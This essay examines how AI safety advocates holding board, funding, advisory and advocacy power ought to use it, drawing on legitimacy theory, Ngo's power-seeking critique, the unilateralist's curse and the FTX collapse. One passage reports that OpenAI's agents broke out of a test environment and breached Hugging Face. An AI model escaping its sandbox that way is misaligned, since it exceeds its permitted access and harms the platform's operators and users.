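# Rules of conduct for AI safety advocates who hold institutional power

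## Who holds this power and what legitimacy means

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through research, funding, policy work or campaigning. Over the past decade, some of them have gone from writing about those risks to holding institutional power. They help choose the directors of AI companies, decide where large sums of charitable money go, advise governments, and run the organisations through which newcomers enter the field. Rules of conduct for these advocates are proposals for how they should use that power, covering honesty, disclosure of ties and funding, respect for proper procedure, and readiness to step aside. Most of the rules are voluntary. Much of the case for them rests on legitimacy, which can mean either that it is right for someone to hold power over others or that those others accept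 it.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples were raising a lot of money, seeking influence inside governments and corporations, favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, and recruiting students. Ngo meant the term as a description, since nobody gets much done without some power. But he thought the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, because it reasons from consequences, feels unusual urgency and concentrates on elites. He offered no measurements, and he added that the big AI companies seek power strongly too.

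### Four kinds of position

The first kind is a seat on a company's board, or on a trust that picks the board. OpenAI's directors used their seats to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors. Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat on the trust from its founding in 2023 until January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the end of his term.

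Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trust owns a special class of stock, which has no economic value but lets it elect a growing share of a seven-person board. Anthropic reported that the trust's appointees became a majority during 2026, but that majority was fragile. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post from October, loops (2026) lists one of the trust's four board seats as vacant, which left its appointees with three of the six filled seats and the chief executive with the tie-breaking vote. Later that month, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's share filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

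Control of philanthropic money is a second source of power. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, leads its grantmaking on AI and biosecurity, according to its staff page *Emily Oehlsen*. In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field.

The power of posts in or near government is harder to define, because an adviser has no vote and influences lawmakers by framing what they consider. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, is a fair example, though he is a jurist rather than a campaigner. He co-led California's Working Group on AI Frontier Models with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li before joining Anthropic's trust in January 2026.

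Leaders of advocacy groups also hold institutional power. In November 2026 Robinson, who had left the trust by then, explained effective altruism to the press as head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the centre supports the movement without directing it. It had 66 core staff at the end of 2025, and part of its influence comes from choosing whom to admit to its main conferences.

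Some people have held roles at more than one of these institutions. Robinson ran the centre while he was still a trustee at Anthropic. Cuéllar moved from the state working group to the trust, and in August 2026 he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. When Anthropic introduced Richard Fontaine, another trustee, it cited his earlier posts at the National Security Council and the State Department. Much of the material in later sections, from disclosure to recusal, concerns problems that arise because one person can have obligations to two institutions at once.

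### Effective altruism and its main funder

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Many adherents later went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing that AI could do enormous good but also destroy humanity. Many AI safety advocates, and much of their funding, came from this movement.

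Effective altruists and AI safety advocates are overlapping but distinct groups. Robinson told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that equating it with effective altruism would be false. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Olvera, who has been a member of the movement since she was a diplomat, writes that many in it, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone.

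Effective altruism has no leader or official spokesperson. By the Centre for Effective Altruism's own count, it is growing again after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been the movement's best-known donor. Li (2026) reports in *CEA is growing again* that use of the centre's programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025 after two years of moderate decline, and that attendance at its EA Global conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943. These figures cover only one organisation's programmes, so they are a rough guide to the movement's size. The movement has had a bad year politically in 2026, with Trump administration officials attacking it by name. Williams (2026) criticises it from the opposite direction, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that it has grown too close to the AI companies.

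Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Its founding donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first AI safety funding to 2015. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from a Facebook fortune, and that the organization has directed about $7 billion across all causes since 2014. Donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz supplied more than $200 million in 2025.

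Coefficient Giving projects that its AI safety commitments will total over $1 billion in 2026, roughly six times the $168 million it committed in 2024. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at $351 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a post on the movement's online forum, reports that Longview Philanthropy directed a little over $60 million in 2025 and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20–40 million. Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure is somewhat hard to reconcile with public statements by its chief executive, Alexander Berger. He expects to give away $2 billion in total this year, about half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. If AI safety took the other half, nothing would be left for farm animals or biosecurity. The AI figure probably counts multi-year grants in full.

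A typical grant now requires active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved an initial $10 million for him to start an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. The staff move quickly because they think transformative AI may arrive within a few years.

The money also affects who gets to scrutinise the industry. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving had awarded the technical laboratory about $36.6 million the previous November, as TNW reported. Berger defends the arrangement by arguing that government will not move as fast as philanthropy and that nobody should want the labs to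 regulate themselves. This defence has some force, but a private donor's choices still helped determine who was equipped to examine a serious accident. The movement is also dependent on its funders, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) lists overdependence on a single funder among the risks the Centre wants to reduce.

### What makes power legitimate

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, used "legitimacy" descriptively. On his account, power is legitimate when the people under it believe it is, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality. Philosophers mostly use the word normatively, for power that meets some standard of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys both uses.

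If legitimacy is only a matter of belief, as Weber's definition implies, the powerful can manufacture it with good publicity. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster" for roughly this reason. He proposed that a power relationship is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of people's actual beliefs, even if they haven't yet judged it. For example, he thought the British electoral system lost legitimacy as its results diverged from the share of votes cast, before most people complained. Weber's view implies that a foundation or trust under public attack has a communications problem, whereas Beetham's allows that it may have a real defect that better explanations won't fix.

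Beetham set three conditions for legitimate power. The power must conform to established rules. Those rules must be justifiable by beliefs that the powerful and the less powerful share, including the belief that the arrangement serves a general interest. The less powerful must also have shown consent through some action, such as voting or signing a contract. Adapted slightly for the cases in this report, these conditions give three sources of legitimacy: fair procedure, good results and the consent of those affected.

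Procedural legitimacy comes from how someone reached a decision. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state that imposes a social order in the wrong way is illegitimate, however just the order may be. Joseph Raz looks at results instead. He considers an authority justified if the people under it do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it, but that consent is not enough, because a ruler who violates natural law has no legitimate authority.

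Suppose Anthropic's trustees become convinced that a new model is too dangerous to release. They follow their trust agreement exactly and appoint directors who share that view, and the board cancels the release. The procedure was fair, and the shareholders had consented, in Beetham's sense, by buying into a company with such a trust. The wider public, which the trust exists to benefit, had not consented. Whether the results were good depends on whether the model really was dangerous, and nobody may ever find out. If it was harmless, the procedure was still fair and the shareholders had still consented, but the trustees could not claim to have done good.

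An advocate who thinks the stakes are extreme will be drawn to a test like Raz's, since preventing a catastrophe is about as good as a result can be. But the advocate's own estimate of the danger usually decides whether the test is met, and the people who doubt that estimate would have to defer to it. Outsiders can check procedure and consent more easily.

Most of this theory is about states, and it may not carry over to foundations and companies. John Rawls took legitimacy to concern coercive political power, and a foundation coerces nobody by giving money away, so his account would barely apply here. Beetham's account fits this subject better because it covers power relations in general. A grantee who depends on one funder is under a kind of power, and a public that lives with the decisions of an AI company's board is too, though less directly.

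### Why self-restraint is a separate question from law

Almost everything on Ngo's list of power-seeking behaviour is legal. A foundation may legally put $160 million into one new research organisation, as Coefficient Giving did in 2026 with Resolution, and it may prefer applicants who share its worries. Beetham argues that legal validity is not enough to make power legitimate, because the rules that confer power themselves need justifying.

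The law also leaves office-holders a great deal of discretion, and self-restraint concerns how they use it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stated mission alongside shareholder returns, but the law does not fix how much each should count. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, loops notes, so outsiders cannot read all the rules under which the trustees act.

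Ngo adds a practical reason, which is that outsiders cannot easily tell a sincere bid for influence from a selfish one. They tend to judge it by its effect on the balance of power and push back whatever the stated motive. He advised working more on legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing safeguards against any concentration of power. A reader of his post later objected that AI safety would have become a partisan issue anyway once voters cared about it. That may well be right, and it weakens the claim that restraint brings goodwill. It does not affect Beetham's point, because power can lack justification even when giving some of it up brings no goodwill.

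### Four grades of adoption

Anyone can endorse a rule of conduct, so the following sections record how far each rule has been put into effect. A rule is *stated* if someone has said it in public, *written* if it appears in a binding document, *followed* if people comply with it in practice, and *enforced* if someone has applied a penalty for breaking it.

Ngo's advice to focus on legitimacy is only *stated*, in a personal blog post, and binds nobody. Anthropic's duty to weigh its mission against returns is *written*, but its directors do this in private, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether they follow the rule.

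The rule that Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company is an example of one that is *followed*. Cuéllar stepped down from the trust when he accepted his post at the company. His departure kept the two roles separate, but it leaves open what would happen to a trustee who tried to keep both. The case also shows that a rule need not meet the grades in order, since outsiders can see people follow this one without being able to read the agreement behind it.

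The clearest example of an *enforced* rule is the one against fraud, which was already law. A criminal court convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, of breaking it, so the penalty came from the state.

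## Arguments for and against holding back

A rule against fraud is easy to defend because the law already forbids fraud, but it is harder to explain why an advocate who expects a catastrophe should give up power that the law allows. Ngo argued in July 2024 that people resist anyone who gathers power, so gathering it can backfire. Another argument is that when several well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who acts is often the one who has misjudged the situation.

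### Ngo's three claims

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo starts from the claim that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking. His examples include fundraising, recruitment, trying to control which values AI systems acquire, and trying to prevent the release of research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Reasoning from consequences encourages power-seeking, because someone who works backwards from a desired outcome will nearly always find that more power would help, whereas someone who starts from duties or good character may find the pursuit of power distasteful. Many advocates also believe that the rest of the world will not act until it is too late, so somebody needs a central plan.

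Ngo claimed that the world has strong defences against power-seeking. By 2024, critics had attacked the withholding of models from the public and AI safety's reliance on billionaires' money. Journalists had portrayed advocates as conspirators, researchers in AI ethics had asked whose values AI systems would follow, and a movement to accelerate AI had formed around open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Ngo thought this suspicion was useful, since people often invent good reasons for a power grab after the fact. He didn't think advocates should always avoid backlash, since bad publicity often does less harm than the effort to avoid it. But he thought the damage accumulates and creates an us-against-them mindset that makes it harder to find out what is true.

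Finally, Ngo expected the struggles to grow. Few people in 2024 regarded control over AI as an important kind of power, so those who did could invest early and gain a lot later. As AI became more important, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles would join in, making it harder for advocates to carry out strategies that depend on winning. The attacks by Trump administration officials in 2026 fit that prediction, but that doesn't show that the advocates' pursuit of power caused the attacks.

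### What Ngo advised

Ngo mainly wanted to make people aware of these dynamics, but he also suggested ways to need less power, such as emphasizing legitimacy. In a reply to a reader, he accepted that advocates who put legitimacy first make it harder to get their own ideas adopted when others disagree.

He also advised advocates to care more about whether decision-makers are broadly competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. He reasoned that almost everyone stands to lose if AI displaces humanity, and that many people make predictable mistakes now only because they don't yet take advanced AI seriously. A level-headed official who starts out indifferent should start to take the risks seriously as they become less speculative, but one who panics under pressure will be a problem whatever they believe.

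Ngo thought his most important advice might be to drop the mindset of "ensuring" that AI goes well. Someone trying to ensure a good outcome has a reason to control everybody who might prevent it. Attempts at control provoke resistance, which makes the outcome look less certain, so the planner seeks more control. Ngo thought nobody should reason this way, except perhaps the US president. He wanted advocates to make contributions that improve the odds if other people cooperate. He suggested that a proposal should be useless in, say, 20% of the scenarios its author fears, or leave 20% of the work undone, because trying to cover the last fifth provokes disproportionate opposition.

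Ngo (2025) extended the argument from strategy to ethics in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk whose transcript he posted in March 2025. He divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three periods. From about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the ideas, and asking which action would do the most good served them well. Then they founded organisations and raised money, which made small lies and manipulations tempting, so they also needed firm rules. Now that they influence national policy, Ngo thinks rules are not enough, because politics has few clear ethical lines. He argued that advocates also need virtue, by which he meant doing the right things for the right reasons, so that others want to work with them.

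The change of scale also makes mistakes more harmful. A start-up that fails does little harm beyond going bust, whereas a misguided attempt to shape AI regulation can do enormous damage. Ngo's warning example was environmentalism, which he accused of causing climate change by blocking nuclear power. He called the example provocative and told his audience to discount it by about 20%. It deserves a larger discount because, as the commenter Noosphere89 pointed out, the companies that produced oil, gas and coal were already causing climate change. Ngo could have made his point just as well by saying that a movement with good aims obstructed one of the cleaner sources of energy. He feared that AI safety could do comparable harm, for instance by centralising power over AI and so making a takeover easier.

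Ngo saw advocates dividing into two camps. One fears that AI will let small groups cause great harm, and wants central control. The other fears that a few people or a few AI systems will dominate everyone else, and wants power spread widely. He hoped for regulation that both camps could trust, with checks and balances like those in the US Constitution.

Another commenter, Raemon, objected that telling people to be virtuous doesn't tell them what to do, because it matters a lot which virtues they have. The objection is fair, and specific rules, such as disclosing funding or staying out of decisions where one has a conflict of interest, are partly an attempt to answer it.

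### The unilateralist's curse

Ngo's argument depends on how other people react, but the argument from honest mistakes would hold even if nobody else noticed what an advocate was doing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider groups whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act without the rest. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

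Suppose that an act is in fact harmful, that N people could each carry it out, and that each has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five people each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful action as worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten people the chance is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides whether the action is taken, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

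The same thing happens in reverse when any one person can block an initiative: the person with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues cite the veto that five countries hold in the UN Security Council. The argument counts equally against an advocate who publishes a dangerous result alone and one who uses a lone veto to stop something useful, so it doesn't favour caution as such. It also counts against AI companies, because the most optimistic company can release a dangerous model whatever the others think.

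"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity": people who can each act or block alone should become less ready to do so, by enough to offset the greater chance that one of them misjudges. They can pool their evidence, demand a larger apparent benefit before acting, or leave the decision to the group while still disagreeing with it. In the paper's model, if only one person can act, they should do so whenever they estimate the benefit to be above zero. Measured in units of the typical error, the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four. As an example of a group decision, American microbiologists suspended their research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until they could discuss its safety together, and a conference the next year agreed on guidelines. In the simple case, if the same five people need a majority before anyone acts, the chance that they do the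 harmful thing falls below 1%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the curse afflicts people who act on their own impression without asking why nobody else has acted. A careful member of the group might reason that their choice matters only if all the others hold back, in which case the others have probably seen something they missed. But if everybody reasons this way and always stays silent, silence is no longer evidence of a problem. The post's solution is for each person with a favourable impression to act only some of the time. In its example, fifteen people have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and each should act on a favourable one about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then still comes out in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone trusts their own impression and 2% if they pool their impressions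 by voting.

### When people make the same mistakes

These figures hold only if people err independently, which is unlikely for advocates who read the same forums and depend on the same funder. Suppose instead that the five people sometimes take their view from a common source that is wrong 10% of the time.

| How the five form their views | Chance that at least one wrongly acts | Chance that a majority is wrong |
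|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 41% | 0.9% |
| From a common source half the time | 25% | 5% |
| Always from a common source | 10% | 10% |

Correlated judgments weaken the unilateralist's curse, because five people who share one opinion can make only one mistake between them. But correlation also makes voting less useful, and a vote among people who all think alike is no safer than a decision by one of them. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, note that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, and in the middle row of the table it still does better than a single judge.

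A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* describes an extreme case. If 90% of a population takes its opinion from one guru, that opinion looks like a consensus in a head count, and the other 10% look like lone actors even if they reached the same conclusion separately. Ngo thought the AI safety community was unusually uniform in its motives. If he was right, its internal agreement that some drastic step is justified is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests, and advocates should consult people who don't share their background. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. A broader base would probably also bring more independent judgement.

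Some historical cases count against the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the colleagues who had access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the past might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler as people who did well to act alone, and points out that society already punishes dissenters in many ways. One reply is that people remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. A better reply is that the vote need not be confined to insiders, and the public might well have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers.

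The 2013 version also warns that conformity helps groups that are already powerful to act together. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, who do less harm if they find it hard to cooperate. Funders, trustees and advisers who always deferred to one another would avoid the curse among themselves, but outsiders would find them harder to oppose. To follow the principle properly, an advocate has to take into account the people the decision affects as well as those with the power to make it.

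### Objections that hit the claims

Some objections challenge Ngo's description of the world. One reader asked whether a woman who goes to a networking event hoping for a job in housing policy is seeking power. Ngo compared the question to asking how many grains of sand make a heap, and said that one event doesn't count but taking every opportunity to pitch oneself to the most powerful people available does.

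That deals with the networking event, but a bigger difficulty is that the term covers both an advocate who asks a government to restrict AI and one who plans to build a powerful AI and enforce the restriction personally. Ngo argued in its defence that outsiders will resist both, whatever the motive. But outsiders can see who would hold the power afterwards, and in a democracy voters can remove the government. The term is useful for predicting suspicion but too broad to distinguish advocacy from a power grab. Beetham's conditions, which concern rules, shared beliefs and consent, are better suited to that.

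Ngo's comparison with other movements is even weaker. When a reader asked how he knew that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought less power, he replied that he had said "most" advocacy groups and wasn't sure.

Ngo disclosed in the post that he worked at OpenAI and that the company had not reviewed the text. His critics accepted that he was sincere, but they objected that OpenAI was trying to gain more power than any company in history, that it would probably benefit from a weaker safety movement, and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to restrain his employer. One of them compared him to a tobacco company employee advising people who worry about smoking, and said the advice may be good but readers should know where it comes from. Ngo's job doesn't make his arguments invalid. However, his claim that advocates seek more power than most groups rests on his own impressions,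 so it is weaker if readers have reason to distrust them.

Ngo has since resigned from OpenAI, according to the podcast Manifold. In a later essay, *What just happened?*, he criticises the field's reluctance to challenge AI companies. He admits that he once voted down a post on the subject because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he calls his past self sycophantic. This lends some support to his critics, but he still argues for restraint, which in his view never meant going easy on the companies. He now argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable.

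The claim about backlash needs narrowing too. A reader observed that the Gates Foundation, Harvard and the trading firm Jane Street all gather money and influence without much trouble. The reader suggested that people resent broken norms and the prospect of losing their own power, and fear that a movement that reasons openly from consequences will stop at nothing. Ngo answered that the Gates Foundation does attract widespread distrust, but he agreed in part and proposed other causes of backlash, including a broad political agenda and opaque dealings with other powerful actors. The amended claim is more plausible, and it is also more useful because advocates can make their dealings transparent without giving up influence.

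Evidence from campaign spending supports both sides. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that spending galvanises opponents when it is too narrow and too visible, as Ngo would predict. But he also reports that conspicuous spending by the AI industry has led candidates to avoid commenting on AI at all, which may suit an industry that would rather not be regulated.

The reader who thought AI safety would become partisan anyway argued that Americans have sorted themselves socially into two political camps, and that without electoral reform, any issue that becomes prominent enough will divide them. If that is true, some of the backlash would have come however little power advocates had sought, and restraint can't prevent it. Advocates would also face a trade-off, since they need public attention to pass laws but that attention divides people.

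Ngo's best counterexample is the movement to accelerate AI. He believes advocates' hostility to open-source models was perhaps the biggest reason it grew from scattered anonymous accounts into an organised political force. Another reader replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any serious safety law. Both may be right, in which case a split was likely anyway and advocates' hostility brought it on sooner.

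### Objections that hit only the remedies

Even if everything Ngo claimed is true, advocates still face companies that seek far more power than they do and have shown little sign of holding back. If advocates raise less money, place fewer people in government and leave a fifth of their plans unfinished, the companies can gain the influence that advocates give up. Power would then be more concentrated than if both sides had fought for it. Will Aldred, replying to *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, proposed that advocates also become more skilled at winning power struggles, even though this is uncooperative. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a response to another of Ngo's posts, similarly recommends working with money and power over trying to reform the field's norms.

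Ngo's answer in the original post was that people already take the companies' desire for power into account. This answer is weak because public distrust hasn't stopped the companies from growing. Bostrom and colleagues offer a better one. They imagine five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They suggest it may be unfair to give the fifth nation a say. By the same reasoning, advocates don't owe deference to a company that would ignore any decision it disliked, and they may compete hard with it. But this doesn't justify misleading the public or bypassing a legislature, since neither has refused to abide by collective decisions.

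The other serious objection is that, if the danger is near, only people who grasp it can be trusted to decide. An official who doesn't understand the risk could make an irreversible mistake, and there may be no time to wait for evidence to persuade them. Lukas Gloor argued in reply to Ngo's post that failing to take AI risk seriously is some evidence of incompetence, and stronger evidence as AI improves. If so, it makes little sense to look for competence while ignoring people's views on AI. Ngo granted the point but thought that people who do take the risk seriously tend to lack a different kind of competence, and that they are good at following abstract ideas to their conclusions but often worse at acting in complex, fast-moving situations.

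The unilateralist's curse weakens the objection. An advocate who is more certain of the danger than everyone else has the most extreme estimate in the group. The others may be less certain because they lack information, and Bostrom and colleagues allow that a vote might be limited to people competent to judge. But someone has to decide who is competent, and an advocate who admits only people who share their alarm has decided the result of the vote in advance.

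One reader who disagreed with Ngo took a more defensible position, which was that neither general competence nor wider legitimacy would be enough, and that people with a rare combination of qualities would have to hold power. But this reader found it suspicious to ask for power now on a promise to use it well later, and wanted every gain in power to come with constraints on its use. So even an advocate who rejects most of Ngo's advice can have reason to accept binding rules of conduct.

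## Integrity after the FTX collapse

The most basic rule is to act with integrity, which here means keeping promises, telling the truth and respecting ordinary moral limits even when breaking them looks likely to do more good. Leading effective altruists had already endorsed this rule in print before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the public learned that its founder had been spending customers' money.

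### Where the money came from and went

FTX let customers trade cryptocurrencies and held their deposits. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had earlier started Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies for its own profit. The terms of service prohibited FTX from using customers' deposits, but FTX let Alameda draw on them, and Alameda spent or lost billions of dollars. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, FTX couldn't pay them. A year later, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, for cheating FTX's customers and investors and Alameda's lenders. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

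Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune peaked at $26.5 billion, according to The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*. He said he meant to give most of it away. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, introduced him in a 2022 interview as the biggest single source of funding committed to the movement and to projects for the long-term future. His foundation's Future Fund listed AI first among its interests, and in September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its views on AI risk. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

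Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, told 80,000 Hours in June 2023 that this money had caused problems even before the fraud came out. People could assume that their colleagues cared about the work when jobs in the movement paid badly, but they couldn't tell once the money arrived. Ord thought he could probably have earned more by giving up philosophy to write prize-winning blog posts.

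Bankman-Fried also spent money on politics. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a January 2022 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he was funding Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied for more spending on pandemic preparedness. That spring his political committee spent more than $10 million on an Oregon primary, backing Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy and who lost. Ord called the political spending a terrible idea, because effective altruists had tried for years to stay out of party politics and one donor could undo that alone. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Some of the money was also stolen. At the sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had known that Alameda was spending customers' funds on political contributions, according to a court reporter's account reproduced in Cowen (2024), *Be careful what you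 announce about your expected value maximization*.

### Doubling the Earth at 51%

Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes matter morally. Utilitarianism adds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Bankman-Fried agreed when Cowen described him as a fairly pure utilitarian in the style of Jeremy Bentham. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral, caring only about a gamble's average result and not how widely the results vary.

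Cowen then offered him a game. With a 51% chance, a second Earth appears somewhere else. With a 49% chance, everything disappears. Would he play, and keep playing double or nothing? Bankman-Fried asked to assume that the two Earths couldn't affect each other, and then accepted. After *n* rounds the figures are:

expected number of Earths = (0.51 × 2)^n = 1.02^n

chance that anything survives = 0.51^n

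| Rounds played | Expected number of Earths | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.4 in a million | 1,048,576 |

The expected value grows by 2% a round, but after 20 rounds all of it comes from a roughly one-in-700,000 chance of ending up with a million Earths. Each round looks worth playing on its own, yet someone who keeps playing forever is certain to lose everything. Cowen pointed this out, and Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

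The mistake is fairly easy to find when the bet is for money. A second billion dollars does less for its owner than the first, and a gambler who wants the fastest long-run growth would stake only 2% of their wealth on a coin like this (the Kelly criterion). Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, knew this argument and rejected it on her blog, where she called people who avoid such bets "lame and not EAs". Bets on lives are harder to fault, because a utilitarian can't easily explain why the people on a second Earth should count for less. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin asks whether to give up the idea that value rises in proportion to the amount or the whole practice of putting decisions into symbols, and she wants to keep calculated risks and big ambitions. So Bankman-Fried was giving a consistent answer to a hard puzzle. Kaplan was harsher at the sentencing, where he called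 him "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth".

Agreeing to an imaginary bet is very different from theft. It is more revealing that Bankman-Fried raised the problem of how anyone would know these were the real odds, then dismissed it. Cowen had stipulated the odds, but outside a thought experiment gamblers have to judge them for themselves. Bankman-Fried also didn't mention that the other eight billion people on Earth hadn't agreed to the bet.

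Naive consequentialism means breaking ordinary moral rules whenever one estimates that doing so will lead to a better outcome. It has the same fault, because the decision rests on that estimate alone and nobody else gets to check it.

### Why a consequentialist might still keep firm rules

Suppose an advocate is thinking of breaking a promise. She believes there is a 90% chance that it works and does 10 units of good, and a 10% chance that someone finds out and it does 50 units of harm. On her figures the breach is worth

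0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4

If the true chance of success is 80%, it is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

The break-even point is about an 83% chance of getting away with the breach, so an error of seven percentage points is enough to turn a good deed into a harmful one. Few people can estimate such odds that accurately, especially when they want the breach to work. An advocate is also more likely to seriously consider a breach when she has overestimated its chances, as in the unilateralist's curse.

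This doesn't yet justify a firm rule. If some of her 90% estimates are right and the others should have been 80%, she still comes out ahead on average unless more than two-thirds of them are wrong. Harm to other people who share her reputation changes the answer. If exposure also does 20 units of harm to her allies, the breach is worth +2 when the true odds are 90% and −6 when they are 80%, so she does harm on average if more than a quarter of her estimates are wrong. If the harm to her allies is 40 units or more, the breach isn't worth making even at a true 90%.

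When one advocate's gamble is exposed, the reputations of other advocates suffer too. If ten advocates each take one such risk, the chance that at least one is exposed is 65%, by the same formula as for the curse, even if all ten judged the odds correctly. Ord told 80,000 Hours that after FTX failed, people who had never dealt with Bankman-Fried came under suspicion. The causes they worked on also lost money that he had promised.

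In the opening talk at an effective altruism conference in February 2023, Ord said utilitarian philosophers had warned for over 200 years against deciding everything by calculating the consequences of each act. They use utilitarianism as the standard for what makes one choice better than another, but recommend making decisions by whatever method leads to good results, which will often be common-sense morality. A consequentialist can therefore keep promises as a policy without believing that promises have value in themselves.

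### Warnings before the collapse

The Centre for Effective Altruism included integrity in its guiding principles in 2017, asking people to be honest and trustworthy and to remember that their actions reflect on the movement. Ord was blunter in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on risks to humanity's survival. "Don't act without integrity," he wrote, because people feel justified in doing anything when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act. He also made the argument from shared reputation, though without numbers, when he wrote that "a single person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause".

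Ord's co-founder, William MacAskill, summed up his version as "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour" in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, while praising Leah Garcés and the animal charity Mercy for Animals. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) quotes the line with some irritation, since the book uses the abolition of slavery as its main example of moral progress but hardly explains the Haitian revolution, and the reviewer couldn't recall any mention of the American Civil War. The complaint is historically fair, because cooperative behaviour was only part of how slavery ended, but it does little to excuse someone who defrauds people while pretending to cooperate with them.

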